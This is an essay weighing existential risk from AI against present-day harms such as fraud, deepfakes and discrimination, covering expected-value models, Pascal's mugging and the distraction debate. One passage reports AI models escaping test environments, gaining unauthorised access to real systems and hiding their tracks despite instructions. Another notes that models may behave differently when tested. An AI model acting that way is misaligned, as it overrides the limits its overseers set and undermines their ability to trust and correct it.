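In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad shows that even if future lives count in full, someone who thinks existential risk is high should hesitate to call reducing it astronomically valuable, because a civilisation in constant danger probably has a short future.

His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, gives every century that humanity survives the same value, v. In each century there is also the same probability r of extinction. Humanity survives the first century with probability 1 − r, the first two with probability (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is

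v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to only 4v, or four centuries' worth of value.

Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, and leave later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity survives, it gains this century's v plus an expected v(1 − r)/r from later centuries, which add up to v/r. The gain from our effort is therefore

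fr × v/r = fv.

Because r cancels out, halving this century's risk from 20% to 10% gains half a century's worth of value, and so does halving it from 2% to 1%. A higher risk gives us more danger to remove, but it shortens the future we save by the same factor. Even removing this century's risk entirely gains only one century's worth of value, however long humanity might last.

Measuring the cut in percentage points weakens the pessimist's case further. Lowering the risk by one point is worth 0.05v if it starts at 20%, but 0.5v if it starts at 2%. Assuming that later centuries are more valuable strengthens the case only a little. If their value grows steadily, so that the tenth century from now is worth ten times as much as the present one, a 10% cut in a 20% risk is still worth only half as much as the present century.

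But fv can be large. If ten billion people live in each century, a programme that cut this century's total risk by a thousandth would be worth ten million lives. Saving that many people with mosquito nets would cost $40 billion, even if the nets stayed as cheap as they are now. Thorstad's result refutes the idea that any reduction in risk, however slight, outweighs everything else, but it does not show that reducing the risk is a poor use of money.

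The usual reply is that the danger may be temporary. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, thought that a civilisation might pass through a "time of perils", in which it has the technology to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control it. Suppose the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls to a much lower level, s. Our effort adds fr to the chance of surviving this century. Humanity must then survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries to reach a safe future worth v(1 − s)/s. The main part of the gain is now

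fr × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × v(1 − s)/s.

The table gives the total value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%.

| Risk per century after the dangerous period | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3v |

The gain is very large only if the danger ends soon and the later risk is tiny. Thorstad doubts both. Pessimists are alarmed because technology keeps becoming more destructive, which suggests that the risk will rise. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds that they say little about how. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose. But Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of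 danger, whereas the worst risks come from new technology. It also assumes that countries spend the best possible amount on safety, although each would rather leave the cost to the others.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period, for example by putting one authority in charge of preventing catastrophes. This is a serious omission in a debate about AI. But an authority that powerful could also create a permanent dystopia, so it would have to be good as well as powerful.

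His critics question whether anyone should be confident that the risk will stay high. *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?* criticises a related model in which the risk never falls below one in 10,000. If this is a yearly risk, the chance of surviving another million years is about 10⁻⁴³, so the model practically assumes that no advanced civilisation can last. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give a very high or very low probability to humanity surviving for a billion years.

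This uncertainty makes a big difference to the sum. Imagine someone who is 90% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century for ever, but gives a 10% chance to it falling to 0.01% from the next century on. Surviving this century is worth 5v in the first case and 10,000v in the second. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% is then worth

0.02 × (0.9 × 5v + 0.1 × 10,000v) ≈ 20v,

which is 200 times as much as in the simple model. Almost all of it comes from the possibility she thinks unlikely. Even a one-in-2,000 chance of lasting safety would roughly double the simple model's result. So Thorstad's argument works against people who are sure that the danger will last, and much less well against people who don't know. But the reply relies on giving a lot of weight to small probabilities of enormous value, and many people distrust that.

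### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

In the thought experiment that philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises you a quadrillion years of happy life if you hand over your wallet. You are almost certain that he is lying, but if there is any chance that he isn't, he can make the promise big enough for the expected value to favour paying him. Most people think that paying him would be a mistake.

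*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that it is hard to say what the mistake is. In its example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. The trade looks excellent, so you accept. He then offers a hundred years at a probability only 0.1% lower, and he keeps making similar offers. After 50,000 trades, your ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, so you will almost certainly die that night.

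Each trade looked better than the last, but together they were disastrous. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. On a "reckless" theory, it is better to give up any certain benefit, however good, for a minute chance of a sufficiently huge one. On a "timid" theory, it is sometimes better to turn down an arbitrarily large increase in a benefit to avoid a minute drop in its probability. On other theories, A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

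The obvious way to be timid is to put an upper limit on value, so that extra good lives add less and less as the total approaches the limit. But the value of saving future people then depends on how many good lives there have already been, so someone deciding whether to fund a long shot today might first have to find out how happy people were in ancient Egypt.

Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020) prefers to accept the reckless option, because the alternatives have consequences like this one. Harris's *Summary* of that paper gives a more ordinary example. A donor with £1,500 can either buy mosquito nets that will very probably save a life or support a project to simulate human brains on computers so that valuable life can continue indefinitely. The project is probably physically impossible, but a fanatic would fund it if the possible benefit were large enough. Russell's *On two arguments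 for Fanaticism* (2021) examined the argument from remote events and a related one. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* has since defended the Egypt argument against Russell's objections, but the dispute is still open.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024) offers a simpler solution. It treats expected value as a tool that fails when values are huge, so people can stop using it in those cases without being irrational. This is a sensible response to the devil's tickets. But to apply it to AI, we need to know roughly how large the values must be before the tool fails, and nothing about the devil's tickets suggests that eight billion lives is large enough.

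Existential risk from AI is a Pascal's mugging only on some ways of calculating expected harm. If the chance of a catastrophe is around 1%, it is no smaller than many risks that people insure against. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, a $10,000 donation has only about one chance in ten billion of preventing a catastrophe. A society that spent $1 billion would have about one chance in 100,000, and governments often pay to remove risks of that size. The estimate of 10²⁴ future people does rely on tiny probabilities in a worrying way, because most of those people would exist only if very speculative things happened. The estimate of 10¹⁴ needs no space travel or digital minds, so a longtermist who wants to avoid the charge of fanaticism should use the smaller estimate.

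### Counting only people alive now

If the deaths of people alive today are reason enough to act, this reasoning about the far future is unnecessary. Governments already have a method for deciding how much to spend on preventing deaths. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. US agencies estimate it mainly from the extra wages people earn for dangerous work, and use figures of around $10 million or more.

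At a value of $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person. US GDP per head is about $85,000 a year, so this seems to justify spending more than a year's GDP to remove the risk.

This calculation is only a first approximation. It compares the value of all the years a person has left, perhaps 40, with the income from one of them. Spread over ten to twenty years, $100,000 is $5,000 to $10,000 a year, or about 6% to 12% of income. The calculation also holds only if the money removes the whole risk. A programme that removed a tenth of it would be worth $10,000 per person. The $10 million figure also comes from choices about small risks, and someone who would pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk may be unable to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1-in-100 risk.

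Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, give a more careful version of the argument for the United States. They consider measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume these measures would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by 0.1 percentage points. Since five billion is at least five-ninths of the world's population, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. On average, this would save 181,500 of 330 million Americans.

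At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, this is worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then discount it at 7% a year for ten years, as if the government paid everything at the start and all the benefit came at the end. That leaves $646 billion, of which about $517 billion would go to Americans who are already alive. Even on these cautious assumptions, the measures are worth more than they cost.

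AI safety and governance take up at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, and most of the rest pays for defences against pandemics. The calculation therefore doesn't show that work on AI passes the test, but it does show that a small reduction in risk would be enough. By the same method, spending $10 billion on AI would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by about one in 65,000.

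Shulman and Thornley think governments should use this argument instead of the longtermist one, which they say "overshoots". If the loss of future generations outweighed everything else, a government would have to tax people heavily and cut pensions and medical care to pay for tiny reductions in risk, and voters would not accept that. They also expect the ordinary cost-benefit approach to achieve nearly as much as the longtermist one, because the best measures against extinction also save present lives cheaply, and each further measure adds less. For example, if safer laboratories and an early-warning system would each halve the risk from engineered pathogens, the first one adopted removes half of the original risk and the second removes only a quarter.

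The two approaches differ most over projects such as underground refuges, which could let a few survivors rebuild civilisation but would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley would fund these projects according to how much citizens are willing to pay for them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year.

### Jones's model of how much to spend

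In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) considers AI alone. He starts from Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. The United States in effect gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit it. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so he asks how much a selfish population, with no concern for future generations, should pay to reduce it.

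People in his model divide their income between consumption and safety. More safety spending lowers the chance that everybody dies at the end of a period of about ten years. They should keep spending until another dollar of safety is worth no more to them than another dollar of consumption. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition is

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life, relative to consumption).

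"Effectiveness" is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious guess and assumes a risk of 1%. A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying these three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so the country should spend nearly 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

For his full results, Jones assumes that spending could remove at most half of the risk, and that spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The optimal spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. It falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people care about one future generation as large as the present one. Jones also ran ten million simulations with the risk anywhere from 0% to 2% and a wide range of other assumptions. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP,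 and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs it was zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

These shares, from the March 2025 draft, are hard to reconcile with the draft's own assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and, in the model, lower the risk of death from 1% to 0.67%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000, so the supposedly best programme costs about four times as much as its benefit is worth.

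The cause seems to be mismatched units. The draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but spending as a share of a ten-year period, which makes the benefit look ten times too large. If both are in years, the best share to spend under the main assumptions is zero, and safety spending becomes worthwhile only when the risk is above about 2.4%. The same correction lowers the rough figure from 1.8% of GDP to 0.18%.

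Jones's broader claim that the world spends too little could still be right. For the United States, 0.18% of GDP is about $50 billion a year, while Shulman and Thornley put all spending on catastrophic risk from AI at less than $100 million a year when they wrote. But the $50 billion figure depends on the guess that effectiveness is 0.01, and the zero depends on the guess about what a year's GDP would buy. Jones's model mainly shows how much the recommended level of safety spending depends on whether that spending works.

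### Whether effort would help

Nobody has measured how much a given sum reduces existential risk, and guesses vary widely. On Jones's main assumptions, $400 billion would lower each American's risk of death by about 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley assume the same money would cut the risk by eleven times as much, though their figure also covers pandemics and nuclear war. Their argument for it seems plausible, but it is not evidence. They ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and to agree that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them.

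Greaves and MacAskill admit that they have no hard data on AI safety work either. They consider how low the numbers would have to be for their argument to fail. If there will be 10¹⁴ future people, the risk is 0.001%, and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 saves 0.001 lives, fewer than it would save if spent on mosquito nets. They call this combination unreasonable. The risk is indeed far below even the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. It is less obvious why the guess about effectiveness is unreasonable, since their own guess is a thousand times as high and has no data behind it.

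Yet the longtermist version holds even if the effectiveness estimate is too high. With the original 0.1% risk and the pessimistic 0.001% effectiveness, $100 would still save 0.1 lives, four times as many as mosquito nets. The version that counts only living people fails under the same assumptions, because $1 billion would save 80 of today's eight billion people, at $12.5 million each, which is more than US agencies usually pay.

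More worryingly, well-meant work could increase the risk. Greaves and MacAskill compare the problem to that of someone in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the distant future. She might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, because she had not thought of the benefits of science. We could be missing something equally important.

Asteroids are a more concrete example. Searching for them is one of the best-understood ways of reducing extinction risk, but Ord thinks developing the technology to deflect them would be a bad idea, because somebody could use it to steer one towards Earth. Some AI safety work has a similar problem. A method that made AI systems follow instructions perfectly would help prevent loss of control, but would also give a dictator perfectly obedient soldiers.

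Greaves and MacAskill reply that we don't need certainty, and that it would be too pessimistic to think safety research is as likely to do harm as good. That is reasonable for work such as testing whether models deceive people, but general faith in "AI safety" isn't enough. They also suggest paying for research into which measures work, or saving the money until somebody finds out. If people disagree about whether a measure would help or hurt, research into it is easier to defend than the measure itself. Saving is a weaker option for AI, since a takeover within a few years would make the savings useless.

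### Which version survives

| Objection | Counting future generations | Counting only people alive now |
|---|---|---|
| The probability is low | Survives unless the probability is minute | Fails if the probability is low enough |
| Later benefits count for less | Fails even at a modest rate | Survives, because the benefits come within decades |
| People who never exist lose nothing | Fails for extinction, but partly survives for permanent dystopia | Survives |
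| The danger may never end | Survives only if lasting safety is a real possibility | Survives |
| Tiny probabilities should not dictate everything | Survives with 10¹⁴ future people, doubtful with 10²⁴ | Survives for spending on a government's scale |
| The effort may achieve little | Survives | Often fails |
| The effort may do harm | Fails unless good effects are likelier | Fails unless good effects are likelier |

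The version that counts only living people relies on fewer controversial ethical assumptions, so it is the better one for a general account of AI harms. It also supports a more modest conclusion. On Greaves and MacAskill's assumptions, $1 billion of AI safety work would save, on average, at most 80,000 of the people alive today, or about $12,500 a life. A government that pays $10 million to prevent a road death should consider that very cheap. But mosquito nets save a life for a third of the price, so somebody who cares only about present people would fund nets first. If the risk were 1% instead of 0.1%, AI safety would cost $1,250 a life, and the same person would fund it before nets.

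The argument assumes that weight should follow expected harm and marginal benefit. This is plausible for a research budget, but less so for a whole society, which also has obligations to people it has wronged. Someone can accept every estimate in the argument, want far more money for AI safety research, and still refuse to take it from the families the Dutch tax authority ruined.

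## The argument for putting present-day harms first

The Dutch state owes compensation to the families it ruined, whether or not the risk of extinction matters more. Some critics go further and argue that present-day harms as a whole should come first. They say that these harms are certain, that the victims are being wronged, that remedies can be tested, and that AI companies profit from talk of extinction. The size of the harms also matters, but the figures are incomplete.

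### How large the harms are

| Harm | Recent figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled fraud | $893 million lost in 22,364 US complaints in 2025 | Money and complaints |
| Sexual deepfakes of children | At least 1.2 million victims in a year, in 11 countries | People, estimated from surveys |
| Discriminatory decisions | No total; tens of thousands of families in the Dutch scandal | People, in a single case |
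| Emotional dependence on chatbots | About 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users in October 2025 | People, as classified by the company |
| Early-career jobs | A 13% relative fall in employment at ages 22 to 25 in the most exposed US occupations | Jobs |

The fraud figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the first edition to track AI separately. It is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime in 2025. According to PPC Land, a marketing trade site, analysts label a complaint as AI-related only if the victim mentions AI. The figure therefore misses the most convincing voice clones, whose victims never suspect AI. But it also includes the whole loss from every labelled complaint, and some of those frauds would have worked without AI.

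beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate of $6.3 billion, which is about seven times the FBI's figure. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have adjusted for victims who never report a fraud, but not for those who report one without realizing that AI was used.

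The data on sexual deepfakes are better. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* (2026) draws on household surveys of about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17 in each country, so it doesn't depend on reports to the police. In some countries, one child in 25 reported that somebody had turned their image into a sexual deepfake. That would be about 40 children in a sample of 1,000, so the true rate could easily be a percentage point higher or lower. Children also can't report images they don't know about. In a separate survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said someone had made intimate images of them without their consent.

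Nobody has a comparable total for discrimination, because rejected applicants rarely find out how the software treated everyone else. Workday, which sells hiring software, told a US court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its tools during the period covered by a lawsuit. The plaintiffs allege age discrimination, which Workday denies. One biased tool could affect applications on that scale, but the figure doesn't measure how many of the rejections were unfair.

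The figure for emotional dependence is OpenAI's own estimate of how many users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It works out to about 1.2 million of the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI also defined what counted as attachment, and attachment is not always harmful. Some people have killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots, but it is often unclear how much the chatbot contributed.

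The employment figure comes from a study of payroll records by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen at Stanford. "Relative" means they compared these young workers with others in less exposed occupations, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Yale's Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the US labour market as a whole in October 2025, but a fall in employment among young people in a few occupations could be too small to show up there. Both findings are more than a year old, which is a long time given how quickly AI has improved.

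These figures count different things, so adding them up would be meaningless. Still, someone who ranks harms by expected size alone would probably not put present-day harms first. If the superforecasters' median estimate of a 0.38% chance of human extinction from AI this century is right, the expected toll is about 30 million deaths in a world of eight billion. The case for putting present-day harms first therefore needs a basis other than expected size.

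### Certainty

One reason to put present-day harms first is that they are known to exist, whereas extinction is conjecture. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that uncertainty grows the further ahead anyone forecasts, making it impractical to plan for distant dangers. They would rather spend limited money and attention on harms that researchers have already documented.

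But the documented harms have already happened, so new spending cannot prevent them. Funding an anti-fraud unit also relies on a forecast, though a very safe one, that fraud will continue next year. The comparison is therefore between a harm with a probability close to 100% and an existential catastrophe whose probability is much lower and less reliably estimated. If that estimate is already lower because the evidence is thin, discounting it again for the same reason would count the thin evidence twice.

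A defender could reply that a probability deserves less weight simply because it is unreliable. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025), AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions, similarly contrasts the known odds of a coin toss with probabilities collected by polling experts about something unprecedented.

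This dislike of unknown odds gives people a reason to avoid AI safety projects that may achieve nothing, but it also gives them a reason to pay extra to escape an unknown chance of death. Which reason is stronger depends on whether they are less sure about the danger or the remedy.

Richards and colleagues make a better argument, that people can safely wait before focusing on existential risk. They say that an AI system trying to eliminate humanity would first need mines, power stations, chip factories and shipping to run without human workers, and that people would see this happening. Each step would be a "checkpoint" at which governments could decide that the risk had become serious. Until then, they could concentrate on harms that already have victims.

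Waiting is reasonable if people would recognise the warning signs and respond in time. But the proposed checkpoints are poor warnings of a permanent loss of control, because an AI system could rule people while still needing them as workers. Richards and colleagues compare humanity's value to such a system with the value of oxygen-producing plants to us, but a system could value humans in this way and still give them little say in decisions.

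Events in the summer of 2026 were a small test of how people respond to warnings. The Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (Phillips, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to cover their tracks, despite instructions not to access the web. Both companies noticed the breaches and paused some evaluations while they added monitoring and safeguards. This was a real response, but a much smaller step than pausing development.

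Richards and colleagues also compare extinction by AI to an asteroid strike, a possible disaster on which societies sensibly spend little. In *The Precipice*, Ord puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from an asteroid or comet at about one in a million per century. The superforecasters' figure for AI is nearly 4,000 times as high, so the comparison works only for someone who thinks even their estimate is far too high. That person would put present-day harms first because of the low risk of extinction, and the certainty of present-day harms would add very little to the argument.

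### Justice and the trapped miner

Loi and colleagues object to comparing the two kinds of harm by size. In their view, benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh violations of basic rights, and calculations of expected value leave out dignity and autonomy. This suggests an argument from justice. Identifiable parties are wronging identifiable people. Anyone who is wronged has a claim to have the wrong stopped and repaired, and slightly reducing everyone's risk cannot cancel that claim.

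Philosophers and economists have long debated a similar question, whether giving more weight to "identified" lives than to "statistical" ones is a bias or a sound moral judgement. In 1968 the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people will rush to send money for a six-year-old girl who needs an operation, but not many will be upset if lower taxes leave hospitals slightly worse and a few more patients die.

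Suppose a miner is trapped underground and will certainly die unless the mining company spends its whole safety budget on rescuing him. The same money would pay for ventilation that lowers the risk of a fatal accident from 0.5% to 0.2% for each of 1,000 other miners. This would save three lives on average (1,000 × 0.3%), so the ventilation looks like the better choice.

Most people would still rescue the trapped man. The philosopher Johann Frick argues that we should compare what each person stands to lose at the time of the decision. The trapped miner loses his only chance of survival without the rescue, while each of the others loses a 0.3-point improvement in theirs without the ventilation. None of them has a complaint nearly as strong as his, and on this view many weak complaints do not add up to a strong one.

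Suppose a sealed envelope contains the names of the three miners who will die unless the company buys the ventilation. Each has as much to lose as the trapped man. Opening the envelope would turn them from statistical victims into identified ones, but it would not make their deaths any worse. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve argue along these lines that we should choose as we would if we had full information. If we know that somebody will die, not knowing their name should not count against them.

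This reply is much less effective for existential risk. Suppose a programme lowers the chance that AI kills everyone from 1% to 0.9%. It saves eight million people on average, but there is a 999 in 1,000 chance that it makes no difference and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it saves everyone. We can't say that somebody will certainly die without the programme, so someone who would buy the ventilation on those grounds needs a further reason to fund the programme, such as the number of people it would save on average.

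A bigger problem for the argument from justice is that most people who would benefit from work on present-day harms are statistical victims too. The FBI received about one AI-related fraud complaint for every 15,000 Americans in 2025. Nobody knows who next year's victims will be, so an anti-fraud campaign resembles the ventilation more than the rescue. Giving priority to identified victims supports compensating the Dutch families and removing a deepfake of a particular girl from the internet, but it gives much less support to putting fraud prevention ahead of AI safety research.

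The remaining claim is that present-day harms involve wrongdoing, which matters a great deal for who should pay. But exposing people to danger without their consent can also wrong them, as a drunk driver wrongs other people on the road even if he hits no one. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, made this kind of complaint when he said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", according to the Associated Press. If he is right about the danger, existential risk is also an injustice, and the people responsible for it can be identified.

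### Remedies with measurable results

People who try to reduce fraud can find out fairly soon whether their efforts worked. PPC Land describes an FBI team that asks banks to freeze stolen money. In 2025 the team acted on $1.16 billion in attempted theft and froze $679 million of it, or 58%. In another programme, agents contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimates the warnings saved them $226 million, or about $60,000 each.

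These programmes deal with all kinds of fraud, not just AI-enabled fraud. Their results need some caution because the team acts on only a small part of internet crime, and the estimated savings depend on a guess about how much more the victims would have lost. Even so, police can compare one year with the next and change what they do. Disappointing remedies are informative too. In one study, warning labels raised the share of AI-generated videos that people recognised from 10.7% to 21.6%, which still left most of the videos undetected.

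The argument from tractability says that effort should go where it achieves the most, and that work on present-day harms is more likely to succeed because researchers can see whether their interventions work. Supporters of existential risk work accept the first claim, which is the principle of marginal benefit. The second is also plausible, since safety researchers cannot observe the same century with and without a new technique to learn whether it prevents an AI takeover.

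Researchers can measure the steps that might lead to an AI takeover. A developer can count how often a model works around its restrictions, change the training, and count again. But a better test result might not mean the model is safer in a real emergency, especially if it can tell when it is being tested. Progress against fraud can be measured more directly, because freezing the money is close to the result that victims want.

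A benefit can be large even if it is impossible to measure. By Shulman and Thornley's method, $10 billion spent on AI safety would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a catastrophe by one in 65,000. No experiment could detect such a small change. A society that funded only remedies with measured benefits would reject this programme even if it was an excellent use of money. Good measurements justify more confidence in a remedy, but they don't show that an unmeasured alternative does less good.

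Many present-day harms are also hard to measure. There is no reliable total for discrimination, and AI's effect on democracy is even harder to assess. Loi and colleagues complain that impressive calculations about extinction draw attention away from "harder-to-quantify but immediate impacts". The complaint is fair but in tension with the argument from tractability, since a funder who insists on measured results will neglect those impacts too.

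### Who gains from talk of extinction

Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), argues that warning that AI might kill everybody is a very effective way to sell it, because a technology that could destroy humanity must also be important enough to deserve enormous investment. Serazio makes a similar point in *Fortune*, in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). Lennard, in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), adds that presenting AI as a choice between apocalypse and salvation leaves out data centres and military AI, while executives get rich.

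Executives do have a motive to exaggerate. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning is not evidence of danger or of safety, so the sensible response is to ignore what executives say and look at everyone else's evidence.

People with no AI product to sell share the fear, which suggests that it is not only marketing. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, recounts that Hinton called Evan Hubinger's estimate of a greater than 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". The Associated Press reports that Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt", and notes earlier resignations over safety at both companies.

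Hubinger still worked at Anthropic, where he led alignment science research. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon and said the company had no plan yet. A company preparing to sell shares to the public would be unlikely to choose that message as marketing.

This is strong evidence that many of the warnings are sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Ball suspects that the technology companies have come to believe their own myth about brilliant men creating something no one else can understand. Staff who spent years among colleagues with these fears may have picked them up from those colleagues, and resigning does not make them independent witnesses. Academics outside the companies are more independent, though many of them know one another and rely on the same arguments.

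Loi and colleagues argue that extinction is a convenient risk for AI companies to talk about, because their profits are safe if AI stays under control and nobody will care about profits if it doesn't. But governments might believe the warnings and act on them by regulating AI. Phillips reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar announced plans in September 2026 for a bill that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI research. It is hard to see how such a law would serve the companies' interests.

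Other rules could suit large AI companies better. Richards and colleagues point out that limiting the open-source release of models makes sense if the worry is an uncontrollable AI, but could hinder transparency and efforts to prevent monopolies. A large company that keeps its models private would lose little from such a limit, while competitors that publish theirs could lose a lot. This is a good reason to check who would benefit from each proposed rule.

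Loi and colleagues also describe a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy that placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that effective altruists gained access to lawmakers, but not that AI companies did, because a charitable funder can support rules that the companies would oppose.

Companies can also gain when people dismiss existential risk, since they may then face fewer restrictions. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* rejects controls like those on nuclear weapons research, and one of its four writers is a vice president at Google. It would be a mistake to reject the essay because of where a writer works, and the same applies to warnings from people at Anthropic.

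### Denying the risk and ranking it lower

People who want to put present-day harms first disagree about existential risk. Seymour calls extinction a "fantasy", which is close to outright denial. Ball's position is less clear. He denies in his title that AI will kill us and describes the threat as a story imposed by the industry, but he says the real answer to it concerns the framing, not the probabilities. Someone could accept his whole account of how the story spread and still wonder whether it is true.

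Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is also sceptical. In a 2023 statement that the institute published, she and her co-authors treated powerful digital minds as imaginary. NeoTeo's *Timnit Gebru says AI doom talk can obscure today’s harms* (2026) summarises her more recent view that extinction talk can distract from present harms and human accountability. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, interviewed her about whether the apocalyptic story is a marketing scheme for seizing natural resources and consolidating power. Someone who thought the risk was real could share these criticisms, because they concern the story's effects.

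Richards and colleagues consider extinction by a rogue superintelligence extremely unlikely but not impossible. They want some research on it to continue, but they object to making it a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The low priority they give it depends heavily on their low estimate of its probability, so it should change if they come to think a catastrophe is much more likely.

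A higher estimate would do less to change AlgorithmWatch's position, because Loi and colleagues reject expected value as a way to settle priorities. They say they take long-term risks seriously but object to making artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with general cognitive abilities, the sole focus. Few supporters of existential risk work ask for that, so a writer could agree with the objection and still give existential risk a large share of the account.

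Loi and colleagues also complain that many forecasts treat AGI as inevitable, even though societies could choose whether and how to build it. This is a good criticism, but fear of extinction does not always make people fatalistic. Sanders and Casar, for example, proposed a bill that treats superintelligence as something a country can refuse to build.

In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic accepts that people should worry about superintelligence but thinks that flawed AI is already dangerous enough. Citing CNN, he describes how a US military analyst used a chatbot for a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot falsely reported that the cargo included parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and US forces set out to board the ship. Planes were already in the air when officials found the mistake. Marcetic points out that a war between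 the US and China could turn nuclear. The error was a documented failure of existing software, but it is alarming mainly because it could have led to a catastrophe.

*Jacobin* published Marcetic and Seymour in the same month, and they disagree about whether the risk deserves any worry. It also published Phillips, who argues that AI companies exaggerate but that the dangers are real. Futrelle (2026) calls for fear and aggressive regulation in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in *The Nation*, another left-wing magazine. Citing "the left" or even "*Jacobin*" as dismissing existential risk is therefore inaccurate, because their own writers still disagree about it.

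## Whether concern about one kind of harm comes at the expense of the other

Writers who disagree about the likelihood of extinction often agree that talk of it distracts people from the harms AI already causes. They claim that giving attention or resources to extinction risk leaves less for present-day harms. Whether the danger of extinction is real does not settle whether this happens, so the claim needs its own evidence.

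### Four claims in one

Critics who call extinction warnings a distraction differ on who is being distracted and from what. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, collected several examples from the weeks after the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, worried that research funding and attention are limited. Joanna Bryson, who works on AI ethics, suspected that the statement was meant to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. These claims would need different evidence, and Riedl could be right even if Bryson is wrong.

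| What extinction warnings supposedly reduce | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Public concern | People who see the warnings worry less about fraud or bias than similar people who don't |
| Media coverage | Editors run fewer or less prominent stories on present-day harms than they would have without the warnings |
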